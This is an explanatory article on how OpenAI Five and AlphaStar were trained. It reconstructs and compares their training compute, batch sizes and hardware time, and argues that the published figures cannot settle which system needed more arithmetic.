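# Compute, batch size and sample counts behind OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

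## The two systems and how they were trained

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are AI systems that learned to play video games at a professional level. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five for the team game Dota 2. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaStar for the strategy game StarCraft II. Both systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to make rewarded actions more likely. They were the largest reinforcement-learning projects on real-time video games in 2018 and 2019, and both laboratories published figures for the hardware and game experience they used.

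OpenAI had expected its project to need new algorithms, but when it announced its victory over the Dota 2 world champions, it wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale" (OpenAI, 2019). Whether the figures support this conclusion depends on what each one measures, which in turn depends on how the training worked.

### The training loop

The player is a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes in what a player could see and gives each available action a probability, and the system then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. In self-play, the opponent is a current or older copy of the network, so it gets stronger as the network does.

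At this scale thousands of machines share the work. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the arrangement for OpenAI Five:

1. Rollout workers, which are ordinary processors (CPUs), run the games. Every 0.133 seconds of game time a worker sends an observation to a separate pool of graphics processors (GPUs). These run the network on about 60 observations at once and return an action for each. One observation and decision make a timestep.
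2. After 256 timesteps, about 34 seconds of play, the worker sends its record of observations, actions and rewards to the optimisers. It does not wait for the game to end. That could take two hours, because OpenAI ran the games at about half speed in order to fit slightly more than twice as many on the same machines.
3. Each optimiser, also a GPU, draws a random selection from the records it holds and computes a gradient: for every parameter, the change that would make the better actions more likely. The optimisers average their gradients and apply the result to the network as one update. The amount of experience in that average is the batch size.
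4. After 32 updates the optimisers publish a new version of the parameters. The GPUs that choose the actions fetch it, and the games carry on under the new version.

"Better" in the third step means better than expected. Besides choosing actions, the network estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the gap between what followed an action and that estimate is the action's advantage. OpenAI Five turned advantages into gradients with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Let *r* be the probability the network now gives an action, divided by the probability it gave when it played the recorded game, and let *A* be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

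min( *r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A* )

where "clip" holds *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was in the recorded game, the formula gives no further credit for raising it, and the same goes for a bad action that has become 20% less likely. This keeps the network from moving too far on the strength of one set of games.

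*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular algorithms for on-policy learning, in which the current network learns from games it has just played. OpenAI also considered Q-learning and evolutionary strategies early on, and PPO was the first method to show any progress.

AlphaStar's training loop has the same structure, but its parts have different names. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues use "actors" for the machines that generate games and "learner" for the machine that updates the network. The actors fetch updated parameters every 10 seconds.

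### What the games demand

Dota 2 puts two teams of five on a square map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. Each player controls one hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts around 45 minutes and runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 timesteps a game, compared with around 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. A team sees only the surroundings of its own units and buildings, and has to guess at the rest. In the two games against the world champions, heroes had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions at each timestep, depending on the hero.

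OpenAI made the problem easier in some respects. Its system played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought the items and controlled the courier, a unit that carries them to the heroes. The network also read about 16,000 numbers from the game at each timestep instead of looking at a screen. According to Berner and colleagues, drawing the picture in every training game would have increased the computation many-fold.

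Competitive StarCraft II usually has two players. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. As in Dota 2, much of the enemy's activity is hidden until a player scouts it. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step. The number is so large because it counts every combination of an order's recipients, which can be any subset of a player's units, and its target, which can be any of thousands of places.

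AlphaStar sets the delay before its next observation, so its steps vary in length. They average 370 milliseconds, about 2.8 times an OpenAI Five timestep (derived: 370 ms ÷ 133 ms), so equal step counts represent different amounts of play in the two systems. AlphaStar makes about 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute game (derived: 600 s ÷ 0.37 s).

### OpenAI Five

The OpenAI Five network that beat the world champions had 158.5 million parameters. About 84% of them were in an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one timestep to the next. Five copies of the network, with identical parameters, controlled the five heroes. Each copy kept its own memory and received an extra input that identified its hero.

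Training began from random parameters and did not imitate recorded human games. The latest version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer faced. Human knowledge entered through the reward function, which OpenAI's staff wrote to give credit for gold, experience and damaged enemy buildings as well as for winning. It also entered through the item scripts, which varied their purchases during training based on what people buy in human games. OpenAI says this was the system's only use of human game data.

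OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. In those ten months, Valve, the game's publisher, changed the rules several times, and OpenAI kept altering the network. Each time, OpenAI preserved the learned skill with a procedure it called surgery, which it used more than twenty times. Engineers enlarged or altered the network so that it initially played just as before, for example by giving new inputs a starting weight of zero, and then resumed training.

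OpenAI made its biggest change to the size of OpenAI Five on 26 August 2018, three days after the agent lost its second game at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. It doubled the width of the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, and the parameter count rose from 43.8 million to 156.7 million. The agent that lost at the championship therefore had far fewer than the 159 million parameters often cited for OpenAI Five.

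In May 2019 OpenAI started training a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final code and game version to measure how much time surgery had saved. Rerun's training included no surgeries or abandoned stretches, so its figures are easier to interpret than OpenAI Five's.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar's network has 139 million weights, but only 55 million are needed to play. The rest, including the part that estimates future reward, are used only in training. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race.

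Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar began by imitating people. DeepMind trained it to predict the actions in 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalized the agents for departing from the imitation network's choices and, part of the time, gave them extra reward for following a build order sampled from a human game. Otherwise the reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

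Plain self-play can go round in circles in StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post of 30 October, explains the trouble with rock-paper-scissors: an agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then to scissors, then to rock again, and no progress results. DeepMind's remedy was the league, a population of agents that train against one another and against frozen copies of their earlier selves. Twelve agents learned at the same time:

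- Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat everybody. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past players, with a preference for those they found hardest.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents, to expose their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that the whole population failed to answer.

Exploiters periodically restarted from the imitation network. The league accumulated almost 900 distinct players over 44 days. The update rule was a policy-gradient method related to PPO but distinct from it. It included corrections for learning from games that an older version of the network had played, and one of its components, UPGO, was new.

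### The agents and their results

The names OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each cover several agents, which played under different rules. OpenAI's project began with a bot that played one-against-one Dota. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists that bot's matches, and its *The International 2018* (2018) reports the project's defeats the following year. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post published on 24 January, describes the first AlphaStar.

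| Date | Agent | Opponent and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2017 | 1v1 Dota bot | Dendi, a former world champion, on stage at The International | Won 2–0 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars, at The International | Lost both games |
| December 2018, announced 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar, first version | The professionals TLO and MaNa; Protoss only, one map, no camera limit | Won 5–0 and 5–0; a prototype with a camera limit later lost to MaNa |
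| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, the reigning world champions; 17 heroes | Won 2–0 |
| 18 May to 12 July 2019 (training) | Rerun | The final version of OpenAI Five | Won over 98% of games |
| Announced 30 October 2019 | AlphaStar Final | Players on the public server Battle.net; all three races, camera and action limits | Grandmaster, the top league, with each race; above 99.8% of ranked players |

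Berner and colleagues give Rerun's end date as 12 June in one place and 12 July in another. Only the July date fits their statement that the run took two months.

OpenAI Five played only two games against OG. Better evidence of its strength comes from the following week, when OpenAI let the public play it and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. People had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play began. Excluding all 3,140, it still won 99.0% (derived: 4,075 wins in 4,117 games). Twenty-nine teams beat it.

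AlphaStar Final's rank is based on 30 games with each race, in addition to the 60 that a half-trained version had played, and is relative to about 90,000 players on the European server. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. The games give a fair estimate of its strength against strangers but, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, do not directly measure how it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

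Matches with people are too rare to track progress during training, so both laboratories used rating scales. OpenAI used TrueSkill, which estimates skill from wins and losses against a pool of 83 reference agents. Random play scores 0, and the version that beat OG scores 254. A gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of the time. DeepMind used a version of Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 84% of games (derived from its formula, in which the win probability is the cumulative normal distribution at gap ÷ 400). The zero points are arbitrary and the opponents differ, so TrueSkill scores cannot be compared with Elo scores.

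### Three measures of size

The size of a training run can be measured by its total computation, the experience used in each update, or the total experience. Computation is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication. OpenAI reports it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The experience used in each update is the batch size, which OpenAI gives either in timesteps or in samples of 16 consecutive timesteps. Total experience is the game time summed over all parallel games, which both laboratories state in years. The published figures for OpenAI Five at the time of the OG match were about 770 petaflop/s-days, batches of one to three million timesteps, and about 45,000 years of Dota.

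Compute, batch size and sample count are related, but a large value of one does not imply a large value of another. Batch size multiplied by the number of updates gives the timesteps processed in training, and multiplying that by the arithmetic per timestep gives the total operations. Using a bigger network or training twice on the same recorded play therefore increases the operations without increasing the amount of play. A run can also process the same number of timesteps through a few updates with large batches or many updates with small ones.

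The two laboratories also reported compute differently. OpenAI gave the total number of operations its optimisers performed. Vinyals and colleagues gave the number of chips and the days they ran, so any operation count for AlphaStar is an estimate based on those figures.

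## OpenAI Five's training compute in petaflop/s-days

OpenAI reported 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five at the time of the OG match. This figure includes only the arithmetic its optimisers performed. Converting it into machines, rental time or money requires further assumptions.

### What the unit measures

A petaflop/s-day is an amount of computation, although the name sounds like a speed. *AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) likened it to the kilowatt-hour. A machine running at 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would take two days to complete one. OpenAI's post compared the training runs of well-known AI systems, and Berner and colleagues followed its method so that readers could compare OpenAI Five with those systems.

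Two of OpenAI's counting conventions affect the totals. First, OpenAI counts an addition and a multiplication as two operations. According to Epoch AI's guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some counting software records the pair as one because chips often carry it out as a single instruction. Such software would report half of OpenAI's total for the same work. Second, OpenAI counts every operation equally regardless of numerical precision, although many chips do 16-bit arithmetic much faster than 32-bit.

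Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak speed, which real training does not reach, partly because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory or from other machines. In large distributed runs, chips typically work at 30–50% of their peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models. Multiplying chips, days and peak speed would overstate the number of operations performed by a factor of about 2 to 3.3 (derived as 1 ÷ 0.5 and 1 ÷ 0.3).

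When OpenAI could not count a system's operations, it estimated compute from chip time, usually assuming that GPUs ran at 33% of their peak. Where it could use both methods, they tended to agree. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 0.0058. For a project that tested 12,800 network designs, counting gave 22 and chip time gave 31. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, a much looser standard than the one it later applied to OpenAI Five.

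Early reports on the Dota project described the hardware rather than the total compute. In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that its system trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores. The GPUs were Nvidia P100s on Google Cloud, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). Converting these figures to a number of operations also requires knowing how long the GPUs ran and at what fraction of their peak speed. The article appeared on 25 June, five days before the run that beat OG began, so the hardware it described was used to train an earlier agent.

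Petaflop/s-days are an even less direct measure of what the training cost, because prices depend on the chip, the date and the contract. Berner and colleagues give shares of spending but no dollar amounts.

### How OpenAI reached 770

Both the network and the number of GPUs changed during OpenAI Five's ten months, so Berner and colleagues could not multiply one speed by one duration. They split the run at every major surgery and every change of batch size. Within a segment, each update then took about the same amount of arithmetic, and they could add up the segments:

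total = sum over segments of (32 × iterations × GPUs × operations per update on each GPU)

An iteration is the 32 updates between one published version of the parameters and the next, and the GPUs are only those used by the optimisers. OpenAI obtained the last term with the profiler in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The profiler adds up the operations in a network's program.

Rerun is the simplest case because it had no surgery and a constant batch size, so it forms a single segment with 512 optimiser GPUs. Berner and colleagues show versions of it up to about iteration 56,000, or 1.79 million updates. For a total of 150 petaflop/s-days, each GPU must have performed about 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per update (derived: 150 × 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ (56,000 × 32 × 512)).

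| Run | Period | Petaflop/s-days | Operations (derived: × 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, to the OG match | 30 June 2018 to 13 April 2019 | 770 ± 50 | 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| OpenAI Five, to shutdown | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 820 ± 50 | 7.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Rerun | 18 May to 12 July 2019 | 150 ± 5 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

OpenAI's post about the victory gives a rounder figure of 800 petaflop/s-days, so there are three published figures for OpenAI Five. The figure for the agent that played OG is 770.

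Berner and colleagues call their error estimate "very crude". They allow about 5% for doubt over which operations belong in the count. The profiler's total includes logging, checks for invalid numbers, and side predictions such as the probability of winning, which the agent does not need to play or train. It excludes work the optimiser machines did outside their GPUs, such as exporting new parameters. For OpenAI Five they allow up to another 5%, because they worked from a simplified history of the run and did not trace every crash and restart. Together these give an error of 5–10%, and the reported ±50 on 770 petaflop/s-days falls within that range at 6.5% (derived). Rerun's ±5 is about 3% (derived: 5 ÷ 150), which is less than the 5% they allow for doubt over which operations to count, so ±8 would fit their reasoning better.

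Neither allowance covers errors in the profiler. Epoch AI found that profilers can greatly overcount or undercount operations, and that they skip some altogether. The count therefore needs a check that does not depend on the profiler, such as an estimate from the size of the network.

### A check from the size of the network

In an ordinary network layer, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. Training then works backward through the layers. For each weight, the chip calculates how the weight should change and what it contributes to the signal sent back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes about four operations per weight, bringing the total to about six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this rule to estimate the training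 compute of language models, counting six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For a network that plays a game, the operations are counted per timestep instead of per token.

OpenAI Five used five copies of a network with 158.5 million parameters, so the rule gives 4.8 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations per timestep (derived: 6 × 158.5 million × 5).

The published total for Rerun, 150 petaflop/s-days, gives a second estimate of operations per timestep. Each update used 983,040 timesteps, so the run processed about 1.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> timesteps (derived: 56,000 × 32 × 983,040). Dividing the total compute by that number gives 7.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations per timestep, about 1.5 times what the rule predicts.

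The profiler's count should be higher because the rule assumes that the network uses each weight once per timestep. That is true of the LSTM, which has 84% of the parameters and accounts for about 4.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations (derived: 0.84 × 4.8 × 10<sup>9</sup>). But the layers that process the observation apply the same small sets of weights repeatedly, to as many as 189 units on the map and to the heroes' abilities and items. To supply the missing 3.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations, the network would have to use each weight outside the LSTM about 4.4 times per timestep on average (derived: 3.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ (6 × 25.4 million × 5)), which is plausible with so many units to process.

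The number of iterations is the least certain input, because Rerun may have continued past 56,000. It averaged about 1,290 iterations a day (derived from 54,000 in 42 days). If it had trained at that pace for all 55 days between its start and end dates, it would have reached about 71,000 iterations, and the result would fall to 5.8 × 10<sup>9</sup>. That is closer to the rule's estimate but still above it.

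Agreement within a factor of two is reassuring because the most likely misreadings would produce much bigger gaps. If a timestep in the batch meant one hero's experience instead of the whole team's, the rule would give 0.95 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations, nearly eight times too few. Confusing timesteps with game frames would introduce a factor of four, and confusing them with 16-timestep samples would introduce a factor of sixteen. The check also makes it unlikely that the profiler skipped the LSTM, by far the largest part of the network. It is too coarse to catch a smaller mistake, such as counting an addition and a multiplication together as one operation.

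OpenAI Five's total of 770 petaflop/s-days is roughly consistent with its reported iteration numbers and batch sizes. According to OpenAI, the agent that beat OG had eight times the training compute of the one that lost in August 2018, so about 96 petaflop/s-days came before the defeat. OpenAI doubled the LSTM's width days later, at iteration 91,471, and the run had reached between 220,000 and 230,000 iterations by the OG match. At Rerun's 7.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations per timestep, the remaining 674 petaflop/s-days imply an average batch of 1.8 to 1.9 million timesteps (derived: 674 × 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ 7.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 32 ÷ the 129,000 to 139,000 iterations). That average is within the range of 0.98 to 3.15 million that Berner and colleagues report.

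OpenAI avoided a lot of guesswork by counting operations. Rerun took 2.1 seconds per update (derived: 42 days ÷ (54,000 × 32)), so each optimiser sustained about 6.7 trillion operations a second (derived: 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 2.1). According to Epoch AI's figures, the average GPU in research papers from 2018 had a peak of 9.4 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and 110 trillion in 16-bit. Rerun's speed per optimiser is 72% of the 32-bit peak and 6% of the 16-bit peak. Anyone estimating Rerun's compute from chip time would have to guess the precision, and a wrong guess could throw the answer off by a factor of more than ten.

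The timetable also supports Rerun's July end date, because OpenAI changed one of the run's settings on day 42, and 12 June was only day 25.

### What the total leaves out

The optimisers took only about 30% of the money that OpenAI spent on the training run. Berner and colleagues divide the rest as follows:

- The GPUs that ran the network to choose actions took about 30%.
- The CPUs that ran the games took about 30%.
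- Overhead took about 10%. It included the machines that coordinated the run, the ones that measured the agent's skill, and the CPUs attached to the GPU machines.

Dividing 770 by 0.3 gives about 2,600, but this doesn't measure operations, because a dollar buys different amounts of arithmetic on different machines. For example, the GPUs that chose actions ran only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter, compared with six for training. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) counts both, for a total of eight, in later OpenAI experiments with one-against-one Dota. By that convention, Rerun comes to about 200 petaflop/s-days and OpenAI Five to about 1,030 (both derived by multiplying the training compute by 8/6). The second figure is rougher because OpenAI Five did not always train on each piece of experience exactly once.

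By this estimate, the GPUs that chose actions did a quarter of the network's arithmetic but accounted for half of the GPU cost. This is probably because GPUs are more efficient on large batches, and these GPUs handled only about 60 observations at a time, while each optimiser processed 1,920 timesteps (derived: 120 samples × 16).

The CPUs ran Dota's own code, which counts of neural-network compute leave out. Rerun used 51,200 CPUs, and OpenAI Five used between 80,000 and 172,800. Hilton and colleagues suggest including this cost by asking how large a network would cost as much per timestep as the game does. Based on OpenAI's spending shares, that network would be about half the size of OpenAI Five's (derived: 30% for games ÷ 60% for both groups of GPUs). They also conclude that it is usually inefficient to train a network that is much cheaper to run than its environment. OpenAI Five avoided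 this inefficiency, but a pixel-based version might not have, because of the cost of rendering every game.

The total also excludes experiments outside the main run. Berner and colleagues say that AI researchers have traditionally left out small studies, comparisons and false starts because the final run is much easier to count. Researchers still do this, and it can affect comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but thought it probably needed more in total once experiments were included.

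The compute left out of a figure for the final training run can be large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Its assumptions put GPT-4.5's final run at between $0.13 billion and $1.2 billion (calculated as 40,000 GPUs × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 per GPU-hour, and 100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3). For OpenAI Five the omitted share was probably smaller, at least after August 2018. OpenAI wrote that by then it was already devoting the "vast majority" of the project's compute to a single model.

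### Where the run begins and ends

Surgery creates a problem that the error bars do not cover. If OpenAI changes the game's rules after five months of training, it can start again from random parameters or perform surgery on the existing network and continue training. Berner and colleagues note that both routes use the same total compute, but the usual method would count only the compute used after the last restart. For this reason, they advise taking OpenAI Five's figure with "a large grain of salt", but they exempt Rerun from the warning.

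Berner and colleagues made what they call a naive comparison with a hypothetical project in which OpenAI trained a new agent for two months after each of about twenty major surgeries. At Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days each, training those agents would have taken about 3,000 petaflop/s-days (derived: 20 × 150), nearly four times as much compute as OpenAI Five used. OpenAI could then have reported only the last agent's compute, which would have made the headline figure one-fifth of OpenAI Five's. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI would probably have made fewer changes in practice.

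Discarded training makes the figure even less certain. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, but 287 days passed between the start of the run and the OG match. Berner and colleagues attribute the difference to restarts and reverts, in which OpenAI discarded recent training and went back to an earlier version. The iteration numbers in their list of surgeries suggest that much of this happened between 23 January and 5 April 2019, when the run advanced by only 8,885 iterations in 72 days, or about 120 a day. In the month after 26 August 2018, it had advanced by about 1,000 a day.

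The formula uses iteration numbers, so it presumably misses training that OpenAI later discarded. If the optimisers had run at their average rate for all of the other 107 days, they would have added about 460 uncounted petaflop/s-days (derived: 107 × 770 ÷ 180). Some of that time must have gone to repairs and idle machines, so the true amount is smaller, but it could easily exceed OpenAI's ±50 margin on the total.

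Rerun's figure of 150 petaflop/s-days avoids these difficulties, and Rerun ended up the stronger player. But that figure covers only the compute for repeating the training after OpenAI had worked out the code, the observations and most of the training settings during the earlier 820 petaflop/s-days. Counting both runs, producing Rerun took at least 970 petaflop/s-days (derived: 820 + 150).

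## AlphaStar's training compute in TPU time

DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 384 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 44 days, or about 16,900 device-days. Converting this to petaflop/s-days requires a guess about what fraction of their peak speed the devices reached. A common guess gives about 2,300 petaflop/s-days, three times OpenAI Five's 770. However, half of the devices only chose actions, and OpenAI's figure excludes that work.

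### The hardware for twelve agents

A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. Vinyals and colleagues gave each of the league's 12 learning agents its own set of machines:

| | Each agent | All 12 agents (derived: × 12) |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v3 devices choosing actions | 16 | 192 |
| TPU v3 devices in the learner | 16 (derived: 128 cores ÷ 8) | 192 |
| All TPU v3 devices | 32 | 384 |
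| Simultaneous matches | 16,000 | 192,000 |
| Processor cores running the matches | about 4,200 (derived: 150 processors × 28 cores) | about 50,400 |

Over 44 days, each agent used 1,408 device-days and the league used 16,896 (derived: 32 × 44 and 384 × 44). After 27 days, the league had used 10,368 device-days (derived: 384 × 27) and produced AlphaStar Mid, which DeepMind tested on the public server.

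The matches ran on CPUs. Each device that chose actions served about 1,000 matches (derived: 16,000 ÷ 16), batching their requests for efficiency. The league's 50,400 CPU cores are close to the 51,200 CPUs that OpenAI used for Rerun, although the two labs may have counted CPUs differently.

"TPU" can mean a single chip or a whole device. A TPU v3 device has four chips with two cores each, according to The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* (2018), and Google Cloud counts the whole eight-core device as one TPU in its documentation. Vinyals and colleagues must have done the same. They state that each agent used 32 TPUs, and they also describe 16 eight-core devices and a 128-core learner. The two descriptions agree only if a TPU has eight cores (derived: 16 + 128 ÷ 8 = 32). Counting the 32 TPUs as single chips would give a quarter of the correct total.

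The 44 days cover only reinforcement learning. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, and Vinyals and colleagues do not give the hardware or duration for that stage. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, says it took about three days for the first version of AlphaStar. If it took about as long for the final version, the 44 days leave out only a small part of the training time.

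The total also excludes the experiments in which DeepMind trained many simplified versions of the system, for up to 10<sup>10</sup> steps each, to find out which parts of the method mattered. At the learner's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 10<sup>10</sup> steps take 2.3 days (derived: 10<sup>10</sup> ÷ 50,000 ÷ 86,400), about 5% of one agent's time in the league. The total includes no training from earlier leagues, because DeepMind started the final one from the imitation networks alone.

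### What "16 TPUs" meant in January 2019

The first version of AlphaStar, which beat TLO and MaNa, used less hardware per agent. DeepMind wrote in January 2019 that it had run the league for 14 days "using 16 TPUs for each agent", but this isn't enough information to calculate the total TPU time.

In the January post, DeepMind did not define "TPU" or explain which machines it was counting. It most likely meant the eight-core device, since the same team used the word that way nine months later. In the final version, each agent used 16 devices to choose actions and another 16 for its learner, so the January figure could cover all of an agent's devices or only half of them.

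The number of agents is a bigger problem, because DeepMind did not publish how many were learning at once in the January league. One of the charts in the post has agent numbers running up to 600, but DeepMind explained that when it branched new competitors from existing ones, it froze the originals, and a frozen agent needs no learner. In the final league only 12 of the almost 900 players were learning at a time, and the January league probably worked in a similar way. Multiplying 600 agents by 16 devices each would therefore probably give too high a total. It comes to 9,600 devices, 25 times as many as in the final league (derived: 9,600 ÷ 384).

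Each agent in the earlier version trained on 16 TPUs for 14 days, or 224 TPU-days, compared with 1,408 TPU-days in the final version. DeepMind therefore increased the hardware time per agent about 6.3-fold (1,408 ÷ 224). The comparison is valid only if both figures count eight-core devices and include the same machines.

### From device-days to operations

Tom's Hardware reports a peak of 420 teraflop/s for the TPU v3, where one teraflop/s is 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. The rating must apply to the four-chip device. A full installation, which Google calls a pod, has 1,024 chips, or 256 devices (derived: 1,024 ÷ 4), and 256 × 420 teraflop/s is 108 petaflop/s, close to the 100 that Google advertised for a pod. The conversion then takes four steps, all of them derived:

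1. 384 devices × 420 teraflop/s = 161 petaflop/s at peak.
2. 161 petaflop/s × 44 days = about 7,100 petaflop/s-days at peak.
3. 7,100 × 0.33 = about 2,300 petaflop/s-days, if the devices averaged 33% of their peak.
4. 2,300 × 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> = about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

The peak of 420 teraflop/s per device is slightly uncertain. The Next Platform gives 123 teraflop/s per chip, or 492 per four-chip device, which would raise every result by 17% (derived: 4 × 123 ÷ 420).

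The 33% utilisation in the third step affects the estimate much more. DeepMind did not report utilisation, so the estimate uses OpenAI's default for GPUs. Epoch AI's range of 30–50% would put AlphaStar's training compute between about 2,100 and 3,500 petaflop/s-days (derived: 7,096 × 0.3 and × 0.5).

That range is based mainly on language models, and AlphaStar may well have had lower utilisation. Its LSTM must process each sequence one step at a time, and each learner core worked on only four sequences at once, so the chip had little to compute in parallel while running the LSTM. Rerun, whose network was mostly an LSTM, reached only about 6% of the 16-bit peak of a typical 2018 GPU. At 10% utilisation, AlphaStar's total would be about 710 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than OpenAI Five's.

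### Why the parameter rule cannot settle it

The rule of six operations per parameter per timestep came within a factor of about 1.5 of the published count for OpenAI Five, but it is not much use for AlphaStar.

With 139 million weights, the rule gives 8.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> operations per step (derived: 6 × 139 million). A learner that processes 50,000 steps a second would perform 4.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, or 0.6% of its peak (derived: 4.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> ÷ (16 × 420 × 10<sup>12</sup>)). At face value, this would mean DeepMind left its learners almost entirely idle.

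The result is so low because AlphaStar reuses many of its weights within a step, which the rule doesn't account for. The network applies the same weights to every entry in a list of up to 512 units and buildings. It also processes a map of 128 × 128 squares with convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights across the whole map. This reuse distorted the result for OpenAI Five much less, because most of its parameters were in the LSTM.

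The learners would have run at 33% of peak if the network used each weight about 53 times per step on average (derived: 0.33 ÷ 0.0062), and at 100% if it used each weight 161 times. The network had hundreds of units and thousands of map squares to process, so an average of 10 uses is as plausible as 100, and the rule does not show whether utilisation was poor or excellent.

A layer-by-layer count of operations would give a better estimate. Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware for this reason, and publishes formulas for common layer types. Vinyals and colleagues released a file of architectural details with their paper. A count based on that file, combined with the learner's speed, would give the learners' utilisation directly.

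The 384 devices probably did not all run at the same utilisation. An agent's learner had the same peak speed as the devices that chose its actions, but it did more arithmetic. It trained on each recorded step twice, and training on a step takes about three times as many operations as choosing an action, so the learner did about six times the arithmetic needed to choose the agent's own actions (derived: 2 × 3). If the devices that chose the agent's actions also chose its opponents' actions, the ratio falls to about three.

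If the learners did reach 33%, the devices choosing actions would have averaged about 5.5% to 11% (derived: 33% ÷ 6 and ÷ 3). The league's total would then be about 1,400 to 1,600 petaflop/s-days instead of 2,300 (derived: 3,548 × (0.33 + 0.055) and × (0.33 + 0.11), where 3,548 is half of the peak total). The real figure could be somewhat higher, because the devices choosing actions may also have run other networks, such as the imitation network.

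Epoch AI's database labels an estimate "confident" if the true value has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of three, according to the definitions reproduced in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Epoch AI's example is a laboratory that discloses the number and type of its chips and how many days they ran, as DeepMind did. For AlphaStar, a factor of three either way gives a range of about 780 to 7,000 petaflop/s-days (derived: 2,342 ÷ 3 and × 3). The bottom of the range is close to OpenAI Five's figure. The top would require the devices to run at 99% of their peak for 44 days, so there is more room for error below the central estimate than above it.

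### Did AlphaStar use three times OpenAI Five's compute?

The common claim that AlphaStar used about three times as much training compute as OpenAI Five comes from dividing 2,300 petaflop/s-days by 770. But the 2,300 includes the 192 TPU devices that only chose actions, and the 770 includes nothing comparable. Counting only AlphaStar's 192 learner devices halves the ratio to about 1.5.

All the figures below are derived from the peak of 7,096 petaflop/s-days for the whole league and 3,548 for the learners:

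| Assumed utilisation | All 384 devices (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of OpenAI Five's 770 | Learners only (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of OpenAI Five's 770 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 710 | 0.9 | 355 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1,419 | 1.8 | 710 | 0.9 |
| 33% | 2,342 | 3.0 | 1,171 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3,548 | 4.6 | 1,774 | 2.3 |

AlphaStar's learners-only total is lower than OpenAI Five's if the learners ran at less than 22% of peak (derived from 770 ÷ 3,548). Utilisation that low is ordinary for this kind of network, so the published figures are not enough to determine which system took more arithmetic to train.

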